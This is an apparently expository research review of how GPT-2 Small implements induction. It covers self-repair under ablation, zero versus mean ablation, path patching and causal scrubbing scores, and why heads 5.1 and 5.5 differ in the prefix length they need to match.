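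Heads can also change their behaviour when others are missing, which researchers call self-repair. In the best-known case in GPT-2 Small, the IOI task, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' individual effects.

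*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this to the weights. The name movers' output normally keeps the backup heads from attending to the correct name, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to it more. The negative name movers, which lower the logit of names they attend to, attend to the correct name less when the name movers are removed, so they suppress it less. They also lower the logit of the correct token on repeated random tokens. If they do this in response to the induction heads' output, removing an induction head would weaken that suppression too, offsetting part of the drop in the correct token's logit.

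It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate like this. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them. They also thought training was unlikely to produce exact duplicates. Heads that look redundant on a task as narrow as random repeats may do different things on the rest of the training data.

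### What a small effect can and can't show

Removing one head at a time can't distinguish a backup from a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues proved this by constructing a model with two components that have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when removed individually. One takes over when a third component fails, and the other never matters. No score based on such measurements of the intact model can tell them apart.

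Their solution is to remove each candidate head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads $S$. The score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ alone, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change from removing $u$ after $S$ has been removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in the logits matters for the output probabilities. With the three name movers as $S$, the score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ordinary single-head removal did so only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When $S$ was a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the new score's success rate fell to 40%, so the method finds backups for particular heads and not just heads that matter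 in a damaged model.

The same subtraction applies to the induction gain. When $S$ is the set of 24 heads, the effect of Head 4.11 grows from 1.9 to 59.4 points. Its small individual effect is therefore no reason to think that the intact model doesn't use it.

An average can also hide large effects on individual tokens. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined four heads in another language model, Pythia-410M, on 5,000 tokens each. On individual tokens, the other components often made up for far more or far less than the removed head had contributed, even where they seemed to compensate for it on average. There seems to be no token-by-token analysis for Head 4.11.

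No one seems to have removed all the stronger previous-token heads from GPT-2 Small and measured copying, which would be the most direct test of how much copying depends on them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested OLMoE as well as Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads reduced accuracy on artificial induction sequences from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads reduced it to 1.30%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to previous-token heads.

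Induction also depends partly on MLP neurons. Wang ranked GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons by how strongly they write to the queries, keys and values of the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the gain by 0.6%, and removing the top 300 reduced it by 3.4%. Removing the top 1,000, which are 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with at most 0.9% for random sets. Some of these neurons may pass on information from Head 4.11, but this experiment doesn't show what they carry.

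### Removing heads from a circuit and from the whole model

Head 4.11 looks much more important in the IOI task, where removing it from the isolated circuit of 26 heads reduced the logit difference by about a third. Removing Heads 4.11 and 2.2 together did little or no more damage than the sum of the two separate removals, so there is little sign that either head compensates for the loss of the other in this task.

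The results differ partly because isolating a circuit already removes most potential backups. The other 118 heads output only their averages, and even the 26 heads in the circuit work only at the positions where they have a role. Head 5.6, for example, gives much of its attention to the previous token but isn't in the circuit, so it can't compensate when Head 4.11 is removed. The circuit experiment measures how much Head 4.11 adds to a few selected heads, while the induction gain experiment measures how much the model loses when everything else is still available.

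Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who isolates one circuit will find that it performs well and that removing its parts ruins it. Removing the same parts from the whole model does nothing, because the other circuit still works. They therefore proposed a test of completeness. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should leave the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ with similar logit differences, so the following gap should be small:

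$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. Removing one class of heads at a time left only small gaps between the whole model and the circuit. So on IOI sentences, losing both previous-token heads seems to hurt the whole model about as much as it hurts the circuit, and missing backups can't fully explain the contrast.

They then searched for the sets with the largest gaps, and found gaps as large as 3.09. All four sets they list include Head 2.2, Head 4.11 or both. One consists of Heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7. This suggests that other heads affect the outcome when previous-token heads are missing, at least when more heads are removed with them. But the gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show that the whole model did better than the circuit, and most of these sets mix heads with unrelated roles.

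The rest of the contrast probably comes from the measures and the tasks. A logit difference falls in proportion to the lost signal, while the loss on a well-predicted token barely changes until the correct token has lost most of its lead over the others. The IOI sentences also repeat only a single name, while a copied block gives the model up to 128 tokens to match.

### Deleting two directions instead of heads

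Wang also kept every head in place and deleted two directions from the residual stream. To choose them, Wang first found the ten directions that align most, in total, with what the attention heads read and write and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Wang then took the two of these that align most with the position embeddings relative to the token embeddings. The deletion replaces each residual vector $x$ with $x - VV^Tx$ before every layer and before the unembedding, where the columns of $V$ are the two directions.

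| Two directions deleted | Gain destroyed | Loss on first block | Loss on copy | Added loss on the Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wang's position-related pair | 92.3% | 12.84 | 11.89 | 1.6 |
| Main directions of the position embeddings | 31.3% | 12.60 | 4.14 | 0.4 |
| Main directions of activations on ordinary text | 87.4% | 18.40 | 16.84 | 7.0 |
| Random | 0.2% | 12.58 | 0.27 | 0.1 |

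The position-related pair makes up only 2 of the stream's 768 dimensions and was selected without measuring induction. Deleting the main directions of the activations removes nearly as much of the gain, but it also makes the first block much harder to predict, so part of that effect is general damage. Deleting the position-related pair hardly changes the loss on the first block.

The deletion still isn't specific to copying. It raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which makes the right token about five times less likely and is three times the increase from removing all 30 heads. The directions are called "position-related" because of how the method picked them, and they may carry other information too. Deleting the main directions of the position embeddings, which are more obviously positional, destroys only a third as much of the gain.

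Removing position information everywhere can't show whether the model uses K-composition or Q-composition, because it would break both. K-composition needs position information to find the token one step back, and Q-composition needs it to point to the earlier occurrence.

A narrower deletion, removing position information only from the input to the induction heads' queries, could distinguish K-composition from Q-composition. Copying should largely survive under K-composition, where those queries mainly need to identify the current token, but should fail under Q-composition.

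### Zero ablation and mean ablation

How important a head appears also depends on what replaces its output. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 9, 10 or 11, depending on the text. Only the variation around 10 carries information. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, a change of at most 1. Zero ablation changes it by 9 to 11, and later components that rely on a value near 10 may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

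Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for this reason, using averages over IOI sentences that preserved the grammatical role of each position. The induction gain experiments averaged over every position, which also removes any positional information the head writes. They also used one set of averages for repeated blocks and another for the Pile, so their figures for copying and for ordinary text come from slightly different interventions.

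There seems to be no published comparison of zero and mean ablation for copying in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, zeroing one head reduced the activity of a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head increased it by 7%. An experimenter who tried only zero ablation would have concluded that this head drives the feature.

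### Effects on generated text

In one experiment, removing induction heads from GPT-2 Small made it repeat itself more, even though these heads copy earlier tokens. Removing the six heads with the highest induction scores raised a measure of how often tokens recur within short windows by 0.31 on average, while removing other heads chosen at random lowered it by 0.02. After "The capital of India is", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "home" to "India". Removing a single head usually had little effect. The increase was largest with about four heads removed and declined as more were removed, perhaps because the text became too disordered to contain much repetition.

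*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the opposite. It took 100 repetitive generated texts and removed induction heads at the point where the repetition began. Fewer of the new continuations were repetitive. But removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, which is likely when every text in the sample already repeats itself, because almost any disturbance can only lower the number that do. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for GPT-2 Small.

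The two findings are compatible if induction heads help prevent loops from starting but also help sustain them once they have started. In the IOI task, the output of Heads 5.5 and 6.9 helps the model avoid repeating "John", and a similar signal might discourage repetition elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that removing important heads makes GPT-2 Small a worse language model, and weak language models often repeat themselves. Random heads are a poor control for this because removing them usually does less damage. A better control would be other heads whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

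## How much of induction on natural text the two-head account explains

Repeated random tokens are about the easiest text for an induction head. In a block of 128 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257, the chance that a given token occurs twice is about 1 in 400. Almost every token in the copy therefore has exactly one earlier occurrence, and the token that followed it is always the right continuation. The rest of the model cannot usefully predict the next token, so any boost to the right token lowers the loss.

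In natural text, a word like "the" may have occurred ten times, each time before a different word. Suppose a match has an attention score of 8 and the start marker has a score of 4, as in the "cat moon tax cat" example. A head that matched only the current token would give each of the ten following words just under 10% of its attention and raise all ten a little. To single out one of them, it would need to match more than one token or use some other clue.

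Copying also competes with ordinary prediction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use an example from a pop song in which "I missed you so" is followed by "bad" and later repeated. Their two-layer model predicts "much" the first time and "bad" the second, so copying outweighs the ordinary prediction. But if "much" started 3 logits ahead and the induction heads added only 2 to "bad", the model would still predict "much". The two-head account could therefore be right about random tokens but describe only part of what these heads do on prose.

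### Induction heads at rest

On most natural text, GPT-2 Small's induction heads attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Li (2026; not the Li who counted 24 induction heads) measured this on 128-token passages from the Pile in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. Heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 put 0.79 to 0.97 of their attention on the start marker. On repeated random tokens, induction heads also attended to the start marker throughout the first copy, but in the second they put 0.84 to 0.93 of their attention on the correct token.

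*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls the resting state "dormant" and describes a head in the larger model Llama 2-7B that is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia text. Removing that head hurts the model's performance in some contexts and makes no difference in others.

Li's averages set an upper limit on how often an induction head leaves its resting pattern. A head that averages 0.97 on the start marker can give most of its attention to other tokens at no more than 6% of positions. For a head that averages 0.79, the limit is 42%. The true figures may be much lower, because the remaining attention could be spread thinly over every position. The heads may be active more often in longer passages, though, because those contain more repeats.

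Head 4.11 doesn't become inactive in this way. Li reports a previous-token score of 0.99 for it, and its previous-token attention stays at that level on repeated random tokens. This fits the two-head account, in which the previous-token head has to label every position in advance because any token might later recur, while the induction head is needed only when a token does recur.

### Literal repeats in real text

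*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting attention heads, adapts the usual induction score to natural text by averaging a head's attention over the places in an ordinary dataset where a pair of tokens recurs. This score uses the same target as the synthetic one, but it is harder to interpret because a head that divided its attention evenly among three equally good matches would get only a third for each.

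The score also misses looser matches. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words share a vowel sound, and predicts another line break. They didn't test GPT-2 Small, and there seem to be no published figures for this score on that model.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared GPT-2 Small's heads on ordinary and repeated real text, but with a different measure. They predict a head's output from the tokens in the context, using the head's average behaviour across a large body of text. The prediction ignores order, so it is the same for "cat moon tax cat" and "cat tax moon cat". Their measure, the deviation, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the actual output and the prediction.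 It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations were in the lowest third of the model's heads. An inactive head is easy to predict because it writes nearly the same vector at every position. Adler and colleagues also took 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and repeated each one exactly. In the second copy, Heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 showed the four largest increases in deviation in the model, each between 0.48 and 0.64. So these heads respond strongly to literal repeats in real text. These increases can't be converted into induction scores, though. The paper gives induction scores of 0.90 to 0.93 for Heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 on repeated random tokens, but none for repeated real text.

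Averaged over all 144 heads, the deviation is too coarse to detect whatever induction happens in ordinary prose:

| Text | Average deviation | Added loss when the context is shuffled (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.46 | 7.09 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 2.53 |
| Random tokens, not repeated | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Shuffling ordinary text raises the model's loss by 2.53 nats, so the model relies heavily on word order there, but grammar depends on order as much as induction does. The deviation for unrepeated random tokens is also inflated, because averages taken from real text fit such unusual combinations of tokens poorly.

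Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read whole words and examined its attention on passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each presented two to four times in a row. After a single presentation, the model predicted the words almost perfectly, while 100 human participants improved only gradually. With a 65-word passage, some heads attended 64 words back, as induction heads should. In the third presentation, they divided their attention between the two earlier copies, attending 64 and 129 words back. This doesn't hurt the prediction when both copies continue in the same way.

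Attention of this kind rose sharply at layer 5 (layer 6 in the paper's numbering, which starts at 1), where Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are. Vaidya and colleagues then added a distance penalty to the attention scores in that layer alone, and fitted the penalty to the human answers. The model's accuracy on later presentations fell towards human levels, and the layer's induction attention also fell. The penalty affected all twelve heads in the layer, so the experiment supports a role for the layer but can't isolate the role of any one head.

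Exact repeats of whole passages are rare in prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that classic induction accounts for under 2% of the attention on prose in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. A small share can matter a great deal at the few positions where a name or phrase recurs. But it also means that the two-head account, when tested on natural text, has to explain many positions where the heads are doing something else, or very little.

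### Testing the account one route at a time

The two strictest tests of the account on natural text used two-layer models without MLPs, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-2 Small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their model, which had eight heads per layer, on OpenWebText. They used attention patterns to identify Head 0.0 as a previous-token head and Heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

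The researchers wrote the two-head account as a list of routes through which information from the text may reach the induction heads. It allows the query to depend only on the current token's embedding, the keys only on the output of Head 0.0, and the values only on the embedding of the attended token. They took all other input to the induction heads from an unrelated text, as in their test of the keys alone, which scored 53.3%.

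The score, called the proportion explained, measures how closely the loss on each token matches the original:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss under the account}}{\text{average change in loss under the baseline}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Both changes are absolute, so a decrease in loss on a token counts as an error, just as an increase does. In the baseline, everything that passes through the two induction heads comes from the unrelated text. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 nats per token.

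The minimal account scored 28.2%, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.50 nats. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added routes in three steps:

| Account | Query may depend on | Keys may depend on | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | current token, directly | output of Head 0.0 | 28.2% |
| More carriers | current token, directly or through any first-layer head | token before the attended one, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
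| Three-token window | current token and the two before it | three tokens before the attended one | 55.2% |
| With general repetition | the same | the same, plus the attended token itself for Head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The second account also allows the values to reach the induction heads through first-layer heads. It keeps the logic of the two-head account and changes only which components carry the information. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream, and the induction heads seem to have learned to read that copy as well as the original embedding. Under the minimal account, the copy comes from an unrelated text, so the query mixes the right word with a wrong one. Allowing the extra paths through first-layer heads raised the score from 48.7% to 72.6% for the query alone, and from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values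 alone.

The keys barely improved, which suggested that tokens further back matter too. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, especially Head 0.6, spread their attention over several recent ones. An induction head could use them to match a longer prefix. After "chief of", for example, matching both words excludes most earlier occurrences of "of". Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. (In GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* labels Head 5.1 a long-prefix induction head.)

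### Repetition without a matching prefix

The last addition is a cruder rule than induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call it parroting: a token that has appeared once is likely to appear again, whatever comes before it. They proposed that Head 1.5 also follows this rule after finding that many of the tokens the three-token account got wrong were names and other words that had already appeared. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, for example, the account gave too little probability to later occurrences of "Bat" and "Newport".

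A head can implement this rule by attending to each earlier token in proportion to how often its type recurs in the training data. Names such as "Brazil" would get a lot of attention from many positions, and the OV matrix would copy them just as it does in induction. The head adds the two kinds of attention score before the softmax, so matching and parroting compete for the same attention. Parroting needs a key that depends on the attended token itself, information that the first three accounts exclude. Supplying this information to Head 1.5 added 18 points to the proportion explained, the second-largest gain of the three steps.

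Induction gives the wrong answer at one point in the same article, which mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model uses induction to predict "Folk", but the next word is "Jazz". With only the routes in the three-token account, the model is worse at induction and so gives "Jazz" a higher probability. This prediction is better, but the change still counts as an error in the proportion explained. That is appropriate because the measure is meant to show how well an account reproduces the model, including its mistakes.

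### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a more general method than path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe as a simpler special case of it. A researcher states which parts of a computation shouldn't matter, or which inputs should be interchangeable at a given point, and replaces the relevant values with ones from another text that meets the description. The researcher can therefore test claims about a head's attention pattern separately from claims about what it copies. For example, they can combine a previous-token head's attention weights from one text with the tokens it copies from another. If the head attends one step back whatever the text, this swap should change nothing.

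A causal scrubbing study of what appears to be the same two-layer model tested only positions where induction tends to help. It selected them by the current token alone, keeping tokens after which counting earlier continuations in the text improves on ordinary two-word statistics. Giving the induction heads an unrelated text raised the average loss at these positions from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores are the percentage of this increase that each account avoids:

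| Account | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads, with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

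The first two additions resemble those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The third concerns Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these heads as if they always attended to the current token barely changes their output, because in the first layer an earlier copy of "Democratic" has the same embedding as the current one.

The last addition covers places where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. The tokenizer can split the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the head then skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a", it attends two tokens back. At a full stop, it gives more attention than usual to the full stop itself. The account uses a short list of such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and takes replacement attention weights only from positions of the same type.

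A less specific account scored higher, at 91%. It let the previous-token head and the three heads that attend to copies run normally on the real text, with no description of what they do. The account that scored 89% is more informative because it includes a description of how these heads behave. In causal scrubbing, as in path patching, making an account less specific can always raise its score.

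### What the percentages measure

The 28.2% score compares how far the model's loss is from the original with how far it moves when the induction heads get the wrong text altogether. It doesn't mean that the two-head account is right about 28.2% of tokens, or that these two steps do 28.2% of the computation. The components' separate scores also don't add up to the total, because their errors overlap. In the path patching experiment, restricting the queries, keys and values one at a time left 51%, 47% and 36% unexplained, a sum of 134%, but restricting all three together left 72%.

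Part of the difference between 73.5% and 89% comes from the way the two studies compare losses. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a token on which the loss rises can cancel one on which it falls. Path patching, as used here, takes the absolute difference on each token first. In this invented example, the account gets both tokens slightly wrong:

| Token to predict | Original loss | Baseline | Account being tested |
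|---|---|---|---|
| second "Newport" | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| "Jazz" | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The average loss under the account equals the original average, so the causal scrubbing measure gives 100%. The absolute errors are 1 and 1 under the account, compared with 4 and 2 under the baseline, so the proportion explained is 67%.

The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their three-token account on the positions used for causal scrubbing, where induction is useful. The average error was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so the account explained 76%, the same as in the causal scrubbing study, which used a different measure. On less common words that had already appeared in the text, where repetition in general is useful, the error was 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444, so the account explained only 46%. These figures can't be compared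 with the 55.2% for the whole dataset, because their paper reports a whole-dataset baseline of 0.432 in this comparison and 0.702 elsewhere.

A more serious objection is that both studies took their replacement inputs from other texts in the same collection. When seven of the eight first-layer heads bring in content from another text, the induction head loses useful information and may also receive false matches, such as a key that indicates that "cat" came before when it didn't. Replacing those heads' output with an average would remove the useful information without adding misleading information, and the minimal account might then score higher. However, an average may be a value that the model never produces, while random text keeps each component's output within its normal range.

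High scores have the same limitation as isolated circuits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their measure tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete, so an account with a high score may still omit duplicate routes.

### Is there an equivalent test on GPT-2 Small?

No one seems to have published a test of this kind for the induction heads of GPT-2 Small on natural text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to the model, but on the prompts that end in a number and a hyphen. Keeping only the routes through Heads 8.8 and 9.1 recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping those through eight heads recovered 98.0%. Those prompts differ only in the number, so a high score is much easier to reach on them than on a large sample of web pages.

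Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran the closest replacement experiment in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, then replaced the head's own attention pattern with the programs' predictions. The best programs for GPT-2 Small had an average overlap of 69% with the real patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without much loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

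They report no separate result for induction heads, and overlap would be a poor test of them. The measure divides the attention that the head's and the program's patterns share by the total that either assigns. If an induction head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention on average, a program that always attends to the first token shares 0.9 out of 1.1 with it, an overlap of 82%, even though the program never performs induction. *Copy Suppression* examines a single head of GPT-2 Small in much more depth, but that head is 10.7, a negative name mover.

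An equivalent test would compute the keys of Head 5.5 using the output of Head 4.11 on the real text and all other inputs from an unrelated text, then measure the loss over thousands of web pages. The strict version would probably score poorly, because Head 5.5 reads a residual stream to which 60 earlier heads and five MLPs have already contributed. Information about the current and previous tokens can therefore arrive in many more ways than in a two-layer model. An account that allowed any component to carry that information could do much better, as it did in the two-layer model.

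General repetition may be less of a problem in GPT-2 Small. The two-layer model has only eight heads in its second layer, so a head that copies may have to serve several purposes. GPT-2 Small has later heads, such as the name movers, that copy names without needing a matching prefix. The resting pattern supports this to some extent. Head 1.5 attends to names from many positions, but a head that gives 0.97 of its attention to the start marker has little left for general repetition. However, Li's range covers Heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1, not 5.5 or 6.9, the two heads that path patching had linked to Head 4.11.

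## Why there are several induction heads: short and long matches

On repeated random tokens, GPT-2 Small's five strongest induction heads all attend to the same place. On ordinary text, they can differ in how many tokens must match before they attend to a position. Suppose an article contains "until the end of March" and "a bag of sugar", and it now reads "before the end of". The current token, "of", has occurred twice before, followed once by "March" and once by "sugar". In short-prefix induction, only the current token has to match, so both words qualify equally. In long-prefix induction, at least two tokens have to match. Only the first passage meets that requirement, with three matching tokens, "the end of", so a long-prefix head attends to "March" and not to "sugar".

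Longer matches are more reliable but rarer. For example, a surname may be split into two tokens and appear a second time after a different word. When the model predicts the surname's second token, only the first token matches the earlier text, so a short-prefix head can complete the name but a long-prefix head can't.

### The two induction heads in layer 5

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues asked why layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. They started from an SAE trained on the combined output of the layer's twelve heads. Each SAE feature is a direction with 768 entries, 64 for each head, so they could estimate how much of feature $i$ comes from head $k$:

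$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Here $d_{i,k}$ is the part of the feature's direction that lies in head $k$'s entries. For each head, they took the ten features with the largest share and looked at the texts that activated them. Head 5.1's features tended to respond where two or more tokens matched. For example, heads 5.1 and 5.5 each have a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. The texts that most strongly activated 5.1's feature all had long matches, one of them four tokens long, while most of the texts for 5.5's feature had a match of only one token.

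Reading ten features per head suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers then tested without the SAE. They built sequences of random tokens in which the repeated prefix had a chosen length, and measured each head's average attention to the token that should come next. With one matching token, average attention was below 0.3 for Head 5.1 and about 0.7 for Head 5.5. With two or more, it rose above 0.7 for Head 5.1 and increased much less for Head 5.5.

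The test on real text used long matches from the kind of text the model was trained on, with the second-to-last token of each match replaced by a random one. For example, "before the end of" might become "before the lamp of", which leaves only "of" to match. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. A random word also makes the sentence odd, which could disturb any head, but 5.5's score shows that induction was still possible on the altered text.

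Kissane and colleagues found the same difference in the heads' outputs. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's logit rose sharply once two tokens matched, while 5.5's stayed roughly constant. They also searched a random sample of text for places where either head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to something other than the start marker. There, 5.1 was mostly following long matches and 5.5 one-token matches, so 5.1 is the long-prefix head in both artificial and natural text.

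The standard induction test hides this difference. When a block of 100 random tokens repeats, only the first token of the copy has a one-token match. The second has a two-token match, the third a three-token match, and so on, so 98 of the 99 scored positions suit a long-prefix head. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, head 5.1 has the highest induction score in the model.

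Prefix length may also explain why path patching on the IOI sentences picked out head 5.5 but not 5.1. Those sentences repeat a single name after different words, so the match is only one token long, which is too short to activate 5.1 much.

### A difference of degree

Head 5.1's jump between one and two matching tokens could come from scores that rise steadily, even though it looks like a rule that requires two. In an invented example, the start marker scores 4, and every other position except the matching one has a negligible score. One head adds 3 to the matching position's score for each matching token. Another adds 5 for the current token and 1 for each further match.

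| Tokens that match | First head's score | First head's attention | Second head's score | Second head's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 88% | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 9 | 99% | 7 | 95% |

The first head behaves much like head 5.1 and the second like head 5.5, although both use the same kind of sum. The first head's attention jumps when the match grows from one token to two, because a one-token match scores just below the start marker and a two-token match scores just above it.

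There is evidence of such a scale in a larger model, Mistral-7B. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* compares the attention that the model's heads give to a position after a match with what they usually give at that distance. Averaged over all heads, weighted by how much they attend, a position gets 1.7 times the usual attention after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that respond strongly to a one-token match, 101 respond at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones, five respond about equally to both, and one responds less to longer ones. The size of the increase varies between heads. Among 13 heads that the paper highlights for copying from far back, a second matching token multiplies the preference for the position by 2 to 8.5.

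In Mistral-7B, matching heads are normally sensitive to prefix length, and there is no distinct class of long-prefix heads. GPT-2 Small's other induction heads may also fall between heads 5.1 and 5.5 in this sensitivity, or outside that range.

### What a longer match requires

In the two-head account, the key and the query each hold one token, which is enough for a one-token match. To prefer "March" to "sugar", the head needs more on both sides:

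| Query at the current "of" | Key at "March" | Key at "sugar" |
|---|---|---|
| current token: of | one back: of | one back: of |
| one back: end | two back: end | two back: bag |
| two back: the | three back: the | three back: a |

Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$. A simple way to score a match of up to $n$ tokens is

$$s(i,j) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\,[\,t_{i-k} = t_{j-1-k}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of a match $k$ tokens back. The two-head account has only the $k=0$ term. Every further term needs an earlier head to bring information to the query as well as to the key. This is a form of Q-composition, but it carries the identity of recent tokens, whereas the "pointer arithmetic" that Olsson and colleagues reported carries the position of an earlier occurrence.

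The information also has to include how far back each token was. A key that held "the", "end" and "of" with no order would match any arrangement of the three. A plain sum can also raise the score of a match with a gap in it. In "the end result was", the key at "was" has "end" two back and "the" three back, so it would score $w_1 + w_2$ even though "result" doesn't match "of". A head that responds only to unbroken matches needs a large $w_0$, or an MLP that has already combined neighbouring tokens into one signal.

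Small trained models show how heads can supply the extra tokens. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes a model with previous-token heads in its second and third layers. The second-layer head writes the identity of token $i-1$ at position $i$. The third-layer head then copies both token $i-1$ and the already stored identity of token $i-2$ from position $i-1$, so position $i$ has both preceding tokens. When the input ends in "nh", a head in the fifth layer attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "nh". Alternatively, several heads in the same layer can attend to positions at different distances back, which is roughly how the two-layer model in the path patching study matched up to three tokens.

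Mistral-7B's keys carry this kind of record, which is weaker for earlier tokens. The same paper that measured the model's match lengths reports that a key's own token enters it with a strength of 4.9, the token before it with 2.6, and the three before that with 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. The heads that write most strongly to such keys are mainly in the first two layers, and those early heads give 0.49 of their attention to the previous token, compared with 0.018 for the average head.

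Nobody seems to have established which heads in GPT-2 Small supply Head 5.1 with the longer prefix. They must be in layers 0 to 4, which rules out Head 5.6. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 could form a chain like the one in the small model. Head 2.2 would write "one back: end" at the earlier "of", and Head 4.11, attending from "March" to "of", would copy that note along with "of" itself. But 4.11 would also have to copy the note in a form that 5.1 can distinguish from the nearer token, and there is no published test of this.

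Existing evidence on composition doesn't distinguish 5.1 from 5.5 either. In Wang's survey of the weights, 4.11 is the strongest writer to the keys of both heads, so that connection alone can't explain why only one of them needs a long match. Wang and colleagues found no earlier head with a significant effect on induction heads' queries, but they tested 5.5 and 6.9 on one-token matches, where a query covering more tokens would make no difference. Kissane and colleagues studied what attention layers write and left open how the heads compute where to attend. The obvious next experiment is to patch the queries of 5.1 on text with two-token matches.

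### From two heads to five

A model has a good reason to use both short and long matches. A long sequence gives a precise prediction if it has occurred before, but usually it hasn't. Statistical language models built from counts of word sequences, which were in use long before transformers, blend the counts for long and short sequences for this reason.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a single two-layer induction circuit can blend matches of different lengths, so each length doesn't need its own head. If the circuit's attention weights are very large, only the longest matches count. If they are moderate, shorter matches also get some attention. The second head in the invented example works this way. In the "before the end of" case, it would give 84% of its attention to "March" and 11% to "sugar".

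Separate heads can help the model predict the right token more strongly when the match is longer. A single head is limited in how much further it can raise the right logit as the match grows, because its attention sums to one. With two heads, a one-token match can activate 5.5 alone, and a longer match can activate both. This would be a reason for the model to have 5.1 as well as 5.5, though no experiment on GPT-2 Small has shown that its predictions depend on this division.

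There seem to be no published measurements of how the other three heads, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, respond to prefix length. In their SAE survey of the whole model, Kissane and colleagues classify 6.9 and 7.10 as plain induction heads and 7.2 as a "non-standard" one, but that label doesn't specify what 7.2 does differently.

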